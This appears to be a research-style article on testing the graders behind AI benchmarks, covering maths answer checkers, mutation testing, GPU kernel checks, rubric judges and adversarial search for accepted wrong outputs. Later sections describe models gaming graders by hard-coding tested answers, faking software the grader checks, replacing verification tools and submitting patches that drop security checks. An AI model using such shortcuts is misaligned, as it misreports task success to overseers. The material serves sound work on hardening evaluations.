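| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade: compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

Two settings of Math-Verify, a widely used library, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. A model's reported maths score can therefore depend on a setting that papers rarely mention.

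Xin found that most of these failures had a simpler cause than the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, which earlier work had blamed. In both settings, Math-Verify accepted one half in LaTeX but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. This should be easy to fix, because a full stop at the end of an answer doesn't change its value.

The cascade instead returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, for example because it could not parse the answer, and accepted all the others. Testers should count such crashes separately from rejections. If they treat a crash as a rejection, a checker that crashes on every wrong answer will appear to have perfect specificity.

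The cascade also made a striking false accept. When the key was a whole number below 10,000, it rejected every answer that was off by one. From 10,000 upwards, it accepted all of them. The cause was its relative tolerance of 0.0001, under which an answer passes if

|answer − key| ≤ 0.0001 × |key|

An answer that is off by one passes if the key is at least 10,000 and fails if the key is smaller. With a key of 1,000,000, an answer could be off by 100 and still pass. Across all key sizes, the checker accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers, while the other three configurations rejected all the off-by-one answers.

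Xin's acceptance rates don't estimate sensitivity in use, because models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based checkers accepted 86% of correct responses from real models on average. The checkers did worse on responses from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers the rules often fail to match. Hand-written rules also miss equivalences that depend on meaning, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

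Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of about 226,000 responses that maths checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all correct responses, and it rises when models get more answers right, even if the checker stays the same.

### When the task is ambiguous

Whether a rejection is an error sometimes depends on how you read the task. Rejecting 2/4 is correct if the question asks for a fraction in lowest terms, but an error if it asks only for the value. Many questions don't specify the form, so whether the rejection gets labeled an error depends on what the person reviewing it thinks is normal.

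One Django task is to stop a date form from crashing when a request contains a very large number. The tests also require the form to return the text "0-0-0", which isn't in the issue describing the bug. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests. Most readers would probably call this a false reject.

A task from the web server Caddy, about a setting that lists several network addresses, is harder to settle. One of the generated test suites in Lu and colleagues' study required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected an officially correct patch. The same suite ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and accepted an officially incorrect patch. The issue mentions neither the empty setting nor the order. Lu and colleagues count both verdicts as errors, but if the order doesn't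 matter, the official tests may be at fault.

For such cases, Aggarwal and Hu propose that tests are fair if they would pass every correct fix that competent developers might reasonably write. These developers know the project and have read the description, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The standard is useful, but people can still disagree about what is reasonable. Even the two model judges' scores differed by at least two points on a four-point scale for 11% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

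The surrounding code can answer some of these questions, for example by showing the wording of the project's other error messages, so OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to it. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the description and the tests, so they may have flagged some requirements that a developer could work out from the code.

For maths checkers, Xin put ambiguous forms, such as answers with a unit or with "The answer is" in front, in a separate category because the right verdict depends on what the checker is specified to accept. Acceptance of scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100% across configurations, which Xin reports as an undocumented difference between them rather than a defect in any one.

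Repairing the task description is usually the best fix. SWE-bench Pro, for example, adds a list of requirements to each task so that models have the information they need to pass the tests. According to the LessWrong audit, however, these lists often include details that the tests never check. The extra details make the task longer without making its grading fairer.

If nobody can change the task, the tester can label an ambiguous exemplar as uncertain and report results with and without it. Suppose 5 of 100 exemplars meant to be correct are ambiguous, and a grader rejects those 5 and 7 others. The false-reject rate is 12% with the ambiguous exemplars and about 7% (7/95) without them.

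### What loosening a grader costs

Loosening a grader to fix false rejects may also make it accept more wrong answers. J improves only if sensitivity rises by more than specificity falls. For example, a maths checker with a 1% tolerance accepts 0.33 for 1/3, which its developer may want, but it also accepts 0.501 for 1/2.

Aggarwal and Hu measured this trade-off on code. From the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, they took 2,186 patches that broke no existing feature but failed tests they considered too strict. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests, telling it to relax only what the description left open. The unrepaired program still had to fail the new tests, and the reference fix and the patches that had passed before still had to pass them. Of the 2,186 rejected patches, 61% passed the loosened tests.

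Some of these patches may be wrong, since weaker tests accept more patches whether or not the original tests were too strict. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 rejected patches then passed. Most of the newly accepted patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the looser tests had wrongly accepted them.

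If all the newly accepted patches on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 solved tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits.

One of their repairs loosened a test too much. According to an issue, the code checker Pylint should have stored its data in a standard data folder, but the tests required a cache folder, and none of the 30 submissions passed. The loosened test accepts the folder named in the issue, but also almost any other path containing "pylint", including /tmp/pylint, which the issue doesn't support. Rerunning the reference fix and the unrepaired program could not reveal this, because neither uses such a path. A test that listed the acceptable folders would have been safer.

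For maths answers, Huang and colleagues had a language model recheck only the responses that a rule-based checker rejected, instead of loosening the rules. In one comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters accepted 59% of the correct responses that the rules had rejected, but 21% of the responses it accepted were wrong. Because the model rechecked only a small share of all responses, over 98% of those the combined checker accepted were still correct. The combined checker also accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct responses than the rules alone did.

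Making a grader stricter can cause it to reject correct answers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for adding tests that catch wrong patches. One of its steps makes the new tests independent of the reference fix's particular behaviour, so that correct alternatives still pass.

After any change that makes the grader stricter or more lenient, the tester should rerun it on both the correct examples and a set of wrong ones, including near misses such as 0.501 and /tmp/pylint.

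## Mutation testing: planting faults to see whether the grader catches them

Mutation testing produces near misses in bulk. A tester takes a correct program, makes many copies with one small fault in each, and counts how many of these mutants the tests reject. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed the method to help programmers find gaps in their own tests. Applied to a grader, it checks for false accepts.

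### The procedure and the mutation score

Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, describe the usual procedure.

1. Run the tests on the correct program, which must pass them all.
2. Apply a set of rules to the program, such as replacing + with − or deleting a statement. Each place where a rule fits gives one mutant.
3. Run the tests on every mutant. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result from before. Otherwise the mutant survives.
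4. Examine the survivors. Set aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, and write new tests to catch the rest.

The result is the mutation score:

mutation score = mutants caught / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

This is the grader's specificity on mutants. Its specificity on the wrong outputs that models really produce may be different.

As an example, the five lines inside this function find the largest whole number in a list.

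```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Suppose the only test is that the list 3, 7, 5 must give 7.

| Change to the program | Result for 3, 7, 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `n > best` becomes `n < best` | 3 | Caught |
| `numbers[0]` becomes `0` | 7 | Survives |
| `n > best` becomes `n >= best` | 7 | Equivalent |

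The second mutant is wrong for lists of negative numbers, returning 0 for −4 and −2, for example. The third mutant sometimes replaces the best number so far with an equal one, which never changes the result, so it is left out of the score. The mutation score is therefore 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5. If the tester adds a test that requires −2 as the result for −4 and −2, the tests catch the second mutant and the score rises to 1.

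A tester who didn't recognise the third mutant as equivalent would get a score of 1/3 and might waste time looking for a test to catch it. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) explains how this also limits test generation. No method can always generate tests that catch every non-equivalent mutant, because you could then decide whether any mutant is equivalent by running it and the original on those tests. In practice, testers remove the equivalent mutants they can find and examine many of the others by hand.

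### Do mutants predict real faults?

Nobody submits mutants to a benchmark, so testing whether a grader catches them is useful only if the result predicts whether it will catch real faults. The argument that the result does predict this has three premises.

1. Programmers write code that is correct or nearly correct.
2. The mutation rules produce the simple faults that separate nearly correct code from correct code.
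3. Tests that catch all the simple faults in a program also catch most of the complex ones.
4. Therefore, tests that catch the mutants will catch most real faults.

Researchers call premise 1 the competent programmer hypothesis and premise 3 the coupling effect. Premise 2 often goes unstated. Shape of Code's *mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (2021) objects that people infer it from premise 1, even though a program can be close to correct without its mistakes looking like mutants.

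The coupling effect has some direct support. Jia and Harman report experiments by Offutt on a few small programs, in which tests written to catch mutants with one change also caught over 99% of mutants with two or three. But those complex faults combined the same simple changes, so the result doesn't show that the tests would catch a misunderstood requirement.

Budd and colleagues proved a form of the effect for decision tables. Each rule marks every condition "yes", "no" or "don't care" and lists the actions to take when an input matches. Each mutant replaces one "don't care" with "yes" or "no". Under certain assumptions, tests that catch all the non-equivalent mutants also distinguish the table from every other consistent table with the same conditions and actions. A table with 10 conditions and 8 rules has 1,024 possible inputs, but catching its mutants takes at most 160 tests.

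One of the assumptions is that no two rules lead to the same actions, and the result can fail without it. Budd and colleagues give two tables that behave differently and a set of eight tests that catches every mutant of the first table but doesn't distinguish it from the second.

For large programs, the evidence is experimental. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they compared the test suite with and without a developer's test that exposed it. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the suite with that test should also catch more mutants. It did for 262 of the bugs, or 73%.

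Just and colleagues examined the other 95 by hand. They concluded that better mutation rules could represent 32 of them but saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63. In 37 of those 63, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to change or replace it. Others were small but unusual. For example, one program checked whether u × v was zero when it should have checked u and v separately, because the product of two large integers can overflow to zero.

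Mutants and real bugs agree partly because a new test often runs code that no earlier test ran, and so catches many mutants at once. New tests that ran no new code caught two more mutants on average, and 40% of them caught no more. Just and colleagues therefore also compared automatically generated test suites on only the code that both suites ran. For 182 of 194 bugs, the suites that found the bug had significantly higher mutation scores than the suites that missed it.

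The number of tests can also create a correlation, since a larger suite tends to catch both more mutants and more real faults. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis and colleagues found only weak correlations after controlling for suite size. But suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Mutants are a good guide to improving tests, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that the tests will catch 90% of real faults.

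Most mutants may also have little to do with real mistakes. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and found that 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. This fits with the 73% that Just and colleagues found, because a bug needs only one related mutant to count. But a test suite can therefore raise its score considerably by catching mutants that resemble no real bug.

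### Faults in code written by models

The competent programmer hypothesis is about human programmers. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, tested whether mutation testing also works for code written by language models. They collected 73,785 faulty programs from five models, removed 43,272 that almost any test would catch, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task, which left 6,066.

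Hamidi and colleagues drew small test suites from a large pool of tests, many of them written by models. Each suite caught as many mutants as the whole pool did. On average, these suites triggered 32.2% of the hard faults, meaning that at least one test input made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. Suites chosen only to run every branch of the code triggered 38.9%. They conclude that mutants do not couple with the faults language models make.

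The suites detected only about 1–2% of the faults, far fewer than they triggered, mainly because the tests contained wrong expected results. This matters less for a benchmark with a correct reference solution, since gold-passes filtering removes tests that contradict it, so 32.2% is the more relevant figure there. That figure covers only faults selected for being hard, and 59% of the original faults were easy to catch. The study is good evidence that a test suite can catch every mutant it is able to and still miss many of a model's subtler mistakes.

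There is also evidence that planted faults help. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to write better tests for its own patches. They made small changes to each patch, kept the variants that the benchmark's tests rejected, and rewarded the agent when its tests caught them. They then ran the agent's tests on a fixed collection of wrong patches that models had written for other tasks. The tests rejected 87.4% of these, up from 73.0% before this stage of training, and accepted more of the correct patches.

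Rewarding the agent only for correct patches gave about a third of the gain. The rest can't all be due to planted faults, because the agent was also rewarded for catching real failed attempts at the same task. Still, training on a mixture of planted and real faults made the tests better at catching new real faults.

A model trained to pass a grader is a harder case. Programmers usually try to write correct code, so their mistakes are probably close to a correct program. Reinforcement learning may instead push the model's wrong outputs toward whatever the grader accepts, which can be very far from a correct program. For example, the model might write a function that recognises each test input and returns a stored answer, which no single small change to a correct sorting program would produce.

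Tests that catch many mutants will still catch some shortcuts. For example, a program that always returns 7 fails the second test of the "largest" function. But a program that stores the right answer for every input in a fixed test suite will pass that suite, however high the suite's mutation score. The competent programmer hypothesis is therefore least reliable for a grader that supplies the training reward, which is also where a false accept does the most damage.

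### Changing the program, the input or the output

Testers also use random changes for other purposes, and it is easy to confuse these with mutation testing.

| What the tester changes | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The program that the tests run | `>` becomes `<` | A fault that the tests don't catch |
| The inputs to a program (fuzzing) | Very large numbers or an empty list | An input on which the program fails |
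| The finished output that a grader reads | A wrong total in a financial report | A fault in the output that the grader doesn't catch |

For a coding task, the program is the output, so the first and third rows are the same. For a maths answer or a report, the tester changes the text directly, as Xin did by adding 1 to the correct answer. Fuzzing, by contrast, looks for faults in a program that may or may not have any. The two methods work well together because mutants are programs with known faults, so testers can use them to check how well a fuzzer's inputs expose faults.

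### KernelBench-M: measuring the check on GPU programs

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, used mutants in this way on KernelBench, the benchmark of code for graphics processors (GPUs). KernelBench runs a submitted program and the PyTorch reference on five random inputs. The program passes if every number in its output satisfies

|output − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

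The check allows some error because rounding can make two correct programs give slightly different results. Other researchers had shown that the check accepts wrong programs and had proposed stricter versions. But they had tested these on at most ten hand-made faults, so nobody knew how much the stricter versions still missed.

Much of the reference code runs inside closed libraries, which cannot be mutated. Du and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new program for each of 188 problems and kept the programs that agreed with the official reference. They applied 124 mutation rules, which produced 10,303 mutants. Removing the 1,594 that did not compile and the 456 that compiled to the same code as the original or another mutant left 8,253.

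#### Why a fault needs a witness

Some of the 8,253 mutants were still equivalent to the original. Others had real faults that no comparison of outputs could reveal, such as writing a value into memory that nothing else used. If a mutant of either kind passes, that doesn't show a flaw in the check.

Du and colleagues therefore counted a mutant only if they had a witness for it, a valid input on which the mutant fails. An input is valid if the correct program passes on it. They found witnesses for 7,384 mutants and excluded the other 869. The official check caught 6,136 of the mutants with witnesses and missed 1,248 (16.9%).

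Requiring a witness ensures that each counted miss is a real fault, but it can exclude real faults that the search failed to expose. Without the requirement, the miss rate would be 25.7%, which is too high if some of the extra mutants are equivalent. The true rate for this set of mutants is between the rate with the requirement and the rate without it.

#### Which faults the check missed

| Kind of fault | Example | Faults with a witness | Missed |
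|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | + becomes − | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes of an array are swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | A tie goes to the wrong element | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | The last few elements are skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Parallel threads don't wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Numbers are stored in 16 bits instead of 32 | 271 | 78.6% |

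KernelBench's check looks strong if a tester plants only arithmetic faults, the classic mutants. It catches 91% of these because almost any random input exposes a wrong sum. The other kinds of fault show up only under particular conditions. For example, GPU programs process data in blocks, and many boundary faults affect only a last block that is partly empty. KernelBench's inputs divide evenly into blocks, so the faulty code never runs.

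More random inputs of the same kind would not help, because the official inputs all lie between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a program that leaves it out still gives the right result on all of them.

The overall miss rate depends heavily on how many mutants of each kind the rules produce. Arithmetic faults make up almost half of the total. If each of the six kinds counted equally, the check would miss about 28%. The 78.6% miss rate for precision faults also depends mostly on one rule, which stores results in 16 bits. That rule produced 183 of the 271 precision faults, and the check missed 169 of those. It missed about half of the others. A tester who reports a mutation score should therefore also report it for each kind of fault.

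#### How an output of all zeros passes

One KernelBench problem applies softmax to 393,216 numbers, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The average share is about 0.0000025. The check allows an error of at least 0.01, roughly 4,000 times the average share, so a program that returns only zeros is within the tolerance everywhere and passes.

The problem gets worse with longer lists, because the shares shrink while the tolerance stays the same. Log-softmax, which returns the logarithms of the same shares, is much less affected. The logarithm of the average share is about −13, so returning zero would be an obvious error. Du and colleagues found 28 mutants of softmax programs that survived because of the tolerance, compared with 9 for log-softmax.

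#### Why harsher inputs can reject correct programs

Testing with more extreme numbers can catch more faults, but it can also make the grader reject correct programs. Suppose two correct programs add 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The first adds from left to right, loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0. The second adds the two large numbers first and gets 1.

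GPU programs can legitimately add numbers in different orders, which produces different rounding errors. The grader's tolerance for these differences depends on the size of the total. When large inputs have mixed signs, they may cancel and leave a small total and a small tolerance, while the rounding errors still grow with the inputs. Du and colleagues found that, in a sum of 4,096 numbers, scaling mixed-sign inputs by more than about 300 made a correct program fail. Much larger inputs of the same sign were safe because the total and the tolerance grew with them.

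Du and colleagues also reconstructed a fuzzing method from another paper, which tests programs with numbers spanning six orders of magnitude. It caught 86.2% of the faults in a larger set, but it rejected correct programs 107 times. The paper came with no code, so errors in the reconstruction may have caused some of those rejections. They had already made one such mistake with KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version of the benchmark. It rejected correct programs when they guessed its input range, but not when they used the published range.

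KernelBench-Verified multiplies the original inputs by four constants (1, 3, 0.01 and −1) and reduces the tolerance to 0.001. These changes raised the share of faults caught by 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 from the new inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. Multiplying the inputs doesn't change their shape, so boundary faults that appear only when a block is partly empty still pass.

#### Choosing two inputs

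Du and colleagues recorded whether each input exposed the fault in each mutant. They could then choose inputs that complement each other. A simple way to do this is to pick the input that catches the most mutants, then the one that catches the most of those remaining, and so on.

| Inputs per problem | All faults with a witness | Held-out faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random (official check) | 83.1% | 82.9% |
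| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Two well-chosen inputs caught far more faults than the official five. Typically, one was an ordinary random input and the other targeted a particular weakness. The random input was necessary because 90 mutants failed only on inputs of that kind.

The figures for all faults are somewhat inflated because every fault counted has a witness, so the score must reach 100% with enough inputs. For the held-out figures, Du and colleagues chose the inputs using half of each problem's mutants and scored them on the other half. This shows that the inputs weren't merely fitted to individual mutants. But the held-out mutants came from the same rules and the same programs, so the 94.8% doesn't estimate how well the inputs would catch new kinds of fault.

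Du and colleagues also tested how much a language model needs to know to write good inputs, using 1,154 mutants that had survived the official check. A model told only that the tests might miss subtle bugs wrote inputs that caught 42.9% of the mutants. It caught 61.0% when given a description of the fault families and the safe range of numbers, and 57.3% when given ten actual mutants instead. The model with the description had more attempts, which could explain the small difference between the last two figures. Still, a description of common faults seems to be about as useful as examples, and a benchmark developer can write one without building thousands of mutants.

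### What mutation testing misses

A grader that catches every mutant may still miss some of a model's mistakes, because a model can make mistakes that no mutation rule produces. When tests catch every mutant, Mohsin and colleagues use the exact form of the rule of three to put an upper bound on the rate of missed mutants, but the bound covers only further mutants from the same source.

Du and colleagues ran a small check of whether the faults their rules produce resemble real mistakes. They asked a language model to write fast, heavily optimised programs for 60 KernelBench problems, without telling it about the fault families. Three of the programs were wrong. One did not compile, and the other two had faults of kinds already on the list. Two faults are too few to show that the list is complete. They also applied the rules to fairly simple programs, so the rules could not produce faults in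 the more elaborate techniques that fast GPU code often uses.

Mutation rules imitate small mistakes, so even better rules would miss deliberate shortcuts. KernelBench-Verified, for example, found submissions that got past the official check with hard-coded results. To find such shortcuts, someone has to try to pass the grader without doing the task.

Mutation testing also can't find an error in the reference program, because it treats that program as correct and every change in behaviour as a fault. If a mutant happens to fix a bug in the reference, the tests get a higher score for wrongly rejecting that mutant.

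The reference can also be too unstable to judge anything against. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench problems where the official reference gave different results in 32-bit arithmetic than in the more precise 64-bit arithmetic. In one of them, 9,379 values differed by more than the benchmark's tolerance. They discovered this before planting any faults, because no program they tried could pass the initial check against the reference. Scores on these two problems are meaningless, and testing more mutants would not have fixed that.

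### Planting defects for rubrics and model judges

The same method works for graders that read documents instead of running programs. The tester starts with a good response, plants one defect and grades both versions. If the grader gives a pass or fail verdict, the defective version should fail. If it gives a numerical score, the tester has to decide in advance how far the score should drop.

In *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, had coding models write 603 programs to grade office tasks such as spreadsheets and financial memos. All 603 gave the reference answer a perfect score of 1.0. Shi and colleagues then changed the most important number in the reference document for 38 of the tasks. None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted document.

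In 25 of the 38 cases the score stayed at 1.0, so the grader missed the error. In the other 13 the score fell, but only by between 0.4% and 10.7%. The mutation score is 0 if "caught" means that the document fails, and 13/38, or 34%, if it means any fall in the score.

These results call for different fixes. The 25 graders need a new check for the number. The 13 already have one, but averaging hides its result. For example, if a rubric has 40 equally weighted items and one covers the headline figure, a wrong figure loses only 2.5% of the available points. Shi and colleagues recommend a hard gate, which fails the whole document if an essential fact is wrong. They keep the item scores as well, because partial credit is useful in training.

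False rejects also do more harm when the check is a hard gate. If the gate accepts "4,200,000" but not "4.2 million", a formatting choice can fail an otherwise perfect report. The tester should therefore also run correct rewrites through the gate.

Planted defects can also reveal that a model judge isn't receiving all of the output. Shi and colleagues had a judge that scored a financial memo from extracted text, without the charts. It gave the reference memo only 0.5, yet it marked the items about charts as correct while noting that it could not verify the data. Once a vision model processed the charts too, the reference memo scored 0.98, and the judge penalised another model's memo for a bar that showed a gain instead of a loss. A tester could plant that error in the reference memo, since a judge that receives no charts has no basis for scoring the two versions differently.

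Scores from model judges can vary even when the output doesn't. Another of Shi and colleagues' judges gave three identical copies of an output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. With that much variation, a 0.1 drop after a defect is planted could easily be chance. The tester should grade the original and the defective version several times each and compare the averages.

*Mubric* (2026) uses planted defects to improve rubrics automatically. A language model first writes a rubric from the task description. The method then plants defects in a reference response, and a model judge scores the original and each defective version. If a defect lowers the score too little, another model revises the rubric to cover it. The method keeps the revision only if a retest shows the rubric has become more sensitive to such defects.

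Text has equivalent mutants too. Replacing "rapid" with "fast" should not change a score, and deleting a repetitive sentence may even improve a report. *Mubric* therefore uses a language model to check that each planted defect is present and makes the response worse. This is weaker evidence than a KernelBench-M witness, because the verifying model can be wrong. If it shares the judge's weaknesses, it may discard exactly the defects that the judge would miss.

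It is safer to start with defects that are wrong regardless of a model's judgment, such as a changed total, a reversed sign, two swapped names or a missing required section. When the change affects a quality like tone or persuasiveness, a person should confirm that the altered version is worse.

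## Searching for wrong answers that a grader accepts

A tester can also search for counterexamples, the wrong outputs that a grader accepts, without following a fixed set of mutation rules. The attacker doing the search can be a person, a program or a model. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks an agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attackers passed without setting up a working display. Some faked the software that the grader looked for, and others replaced the tool it used to check.

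### The search-and-repair loop

A full search also repairs what it finds.

1. The attacker proposes an output meant to pass without doing the task.
2. The tester runs the grader on it.
3. If the output passes, the tester establishes that it is wrong by some means other than the grader.
4. The tester repairs the grader so that it rejects the output.
5. The tester reruns the repaired grader on the reference solution and other correct solutions, which must pass, and on all earlier counterexamples, which must fail.
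6. The attacker starts again on the repaired grader, until it finds nothing more or the budget runs out.

Repeating the search matters because a task often has several unrelated weaknesses. For instance, checking that the resolution tool is genuine would not stop an agent from faking the display software.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured what each part of the loop contributes on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They first isolated the grader in its own container, which receives only the agent's output files, so the agent can't tamper with the grader itself. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then attacked and repaired each grader. The table shows how the stronger Claude Opus 5 did afterwards, both when solving the tasks honestly and when attacking with the grader's code in view.

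| State of the grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 99% |
| Isolated | 94% | 96% |
| Isolated, one repair with checks on correct solutions | 94% | 83% |
| Isolated, one repair without those checks | 83% | 73% |
| Isolated, full loop | 91% | 63% |

The single repairs used up to 15 successful attacks collected in advance. Without the checks in step 5, a repair stopped more attacks but also rejected many more honest attempts. The full loop stopped more attacks than that repair and rejected fewer honest attempts, though most attacks still succeeded.

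Rerunning only the reference solution in step 5 can miss repairs that make the grader reject honest programs. Zhong and colleagues reran only the reference on KernelBench to save time, and their repairs blocked a standard way of loading custom GPU code. The task's instructions demonstrate this method, but the reference doesn't use it, so the reference kept passing. After all the repairs, the grader rejected every honest program by Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the original grader had accepted 98%. When Zhong and colleagues relaxed two of the repairs, 98% passed again and all the recorded attacks still failed.

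### Deliberate shortcuts and honest mistakes

Some wrong outputs pass because they were written to get past the grader, and others because an honest attempt contains a mistake that the grader doesn't check for. Early work on weak tests focused on honest mistakes. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) examines HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with fewer than ten tests each on average. One task asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then removed duplicates in a way that can undo the sorting, yet it passed every test.

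EvalPlus, a method by Liu and colleagues, used ChatGPT to write about 30 varied inputs for each task, then made small automated changes to these to produce about a thousand more. It compared each submission's results with those of a reference solution. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models overtook ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues also checked the reference solutions against their own and found defects in 18 of the reference solutions.

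Most of the extra tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected about 11 tests per task that caught the same mutants as the full set, and GPT-4 scored 82.9% on them. It scored 78.7% on about 14 tests per task chosen to catch other models' wrong programs, much closer to its 76.2% on the full set. Real wrong answers were therefore a better guide than mutants for choosing tests.

A false accept distorts a benchmark score whether or not anyone intended it, but the right fix depends on the cause. Testing with more varied inputs catches many honest mistakes, as well as programs that store the expected answers. It does little against an agent that tampers with the grader; preventing that requires isolating the grader. In Zeng and colleagues' study, isolation alone cut the success rate of attacks using publicly known tricks from 95% to 18% for Opus 5. It barely affected attacks that exploited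 what the grader failed to check.

The output alone often doesn't show whether a shortcut was deliberate. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe a task in which a program moves readers' notes between books and reports how many it could not move because of a conflict. One model's program always reported one conflict, and the only relevant test contained one. The model may have been cheating, or it may have taken the number from the instructions, which describe their example as recording "one failure". Yao and colleagues call the program wrong and make no claim about the model's intent.

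### Proving that an accepted output is wrong

An attacker told to cheat may solve the task anyway. In Zhong and colleagues' audit of terminal tasks, a model judge classed a quarter of the 4,848 passing attacks as honest solutions. Counting every pass as a grader error would therefore make a grader look worse than it is.

Rajan audited 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks by comparing patches that passed the tests with the reference fix. An attacker model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and was told not to submit that fix. It proposed up to three patches per task. Rajan first compared the text of each passing patch with the reference, ignoring formatting. If the text differed, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of these the issue describes. Rajan then ran the script on both the patch and the reference.

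| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | With one that behaves differently from the reference | With a difference on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference (average of three runs) | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the counterexamples were plainly shortcuts, such as patches that worked only for the exact values in the tests. Others were partial fixes.

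The 21.8% figure is stricter than the 57.8% figure because it counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes. Two correct fixes may behave differently on other inputs, so a difference on a described input is much stronger evidence of a mistake. It still isn't conclusive, because the reference may be wrong and a model decided which inputs the issue describes. Rajan also read the differing patches from Sonnet 4 and judged that the grader had accepted a real hack in 16.3% of tasks, which lies between that attacker's 8.2% and 22.4%.

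The comparison follows a method from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), which automatically writes tests that expose differences between two patches. According to Yao and colleagues, only 29% of the differing patches reviewed there could be confirmed as incorrect, and most could not be judged either way.

Checking that a passing patch is actually wrong matters even more when the attacker hasn't seen the reference. When Rajan removed the reference from the prompt, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches (31%) were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the prompt showed the reference and forbade the model from using it. If a bug needs a one-line fix, the shortest patch that passes may be the correct one. The model may also have memorised some of these fixes, since the benchmark is public. It labelled one of its supposed exploits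 a "minimal true fix".

The rates also depend on the sample, which covers only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. Because they come from a deliberate search, they don't measure how often the grader errs on ordinary outputs.

### Re-examining outputs that already passed

A tester can look for wrong answers that arise in ordinary use by checking outputs the grader has already accepted. This measures the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, not the false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that are accepted.

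Rajan did this with public training data. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 trajectories, which are records of an agent's attempts at coding tasks, and used them to train a coding model. Each trajectory was included because its patch had passed the tests. Rajan excluded patches identical to the reference and compared 873 of the others with it. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. It considered most of the other differences on described inputs harmless, such as a different order of results.

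The wrong fixes included one that recognised the tested input, one that dropped security checks and one that loaded only part of the required data. A second Claude model agreed with 56 of the 60 "wrong" verdicts and added 32 of its own, so the estimated share of wrong fixes ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%. Nobody labelled any case by hand, and the models that made these judgements all came from one family, so their agreement may partly reflect shared blind spots. The same procedure gave 5.4% on a second training set, R2E-Gym.

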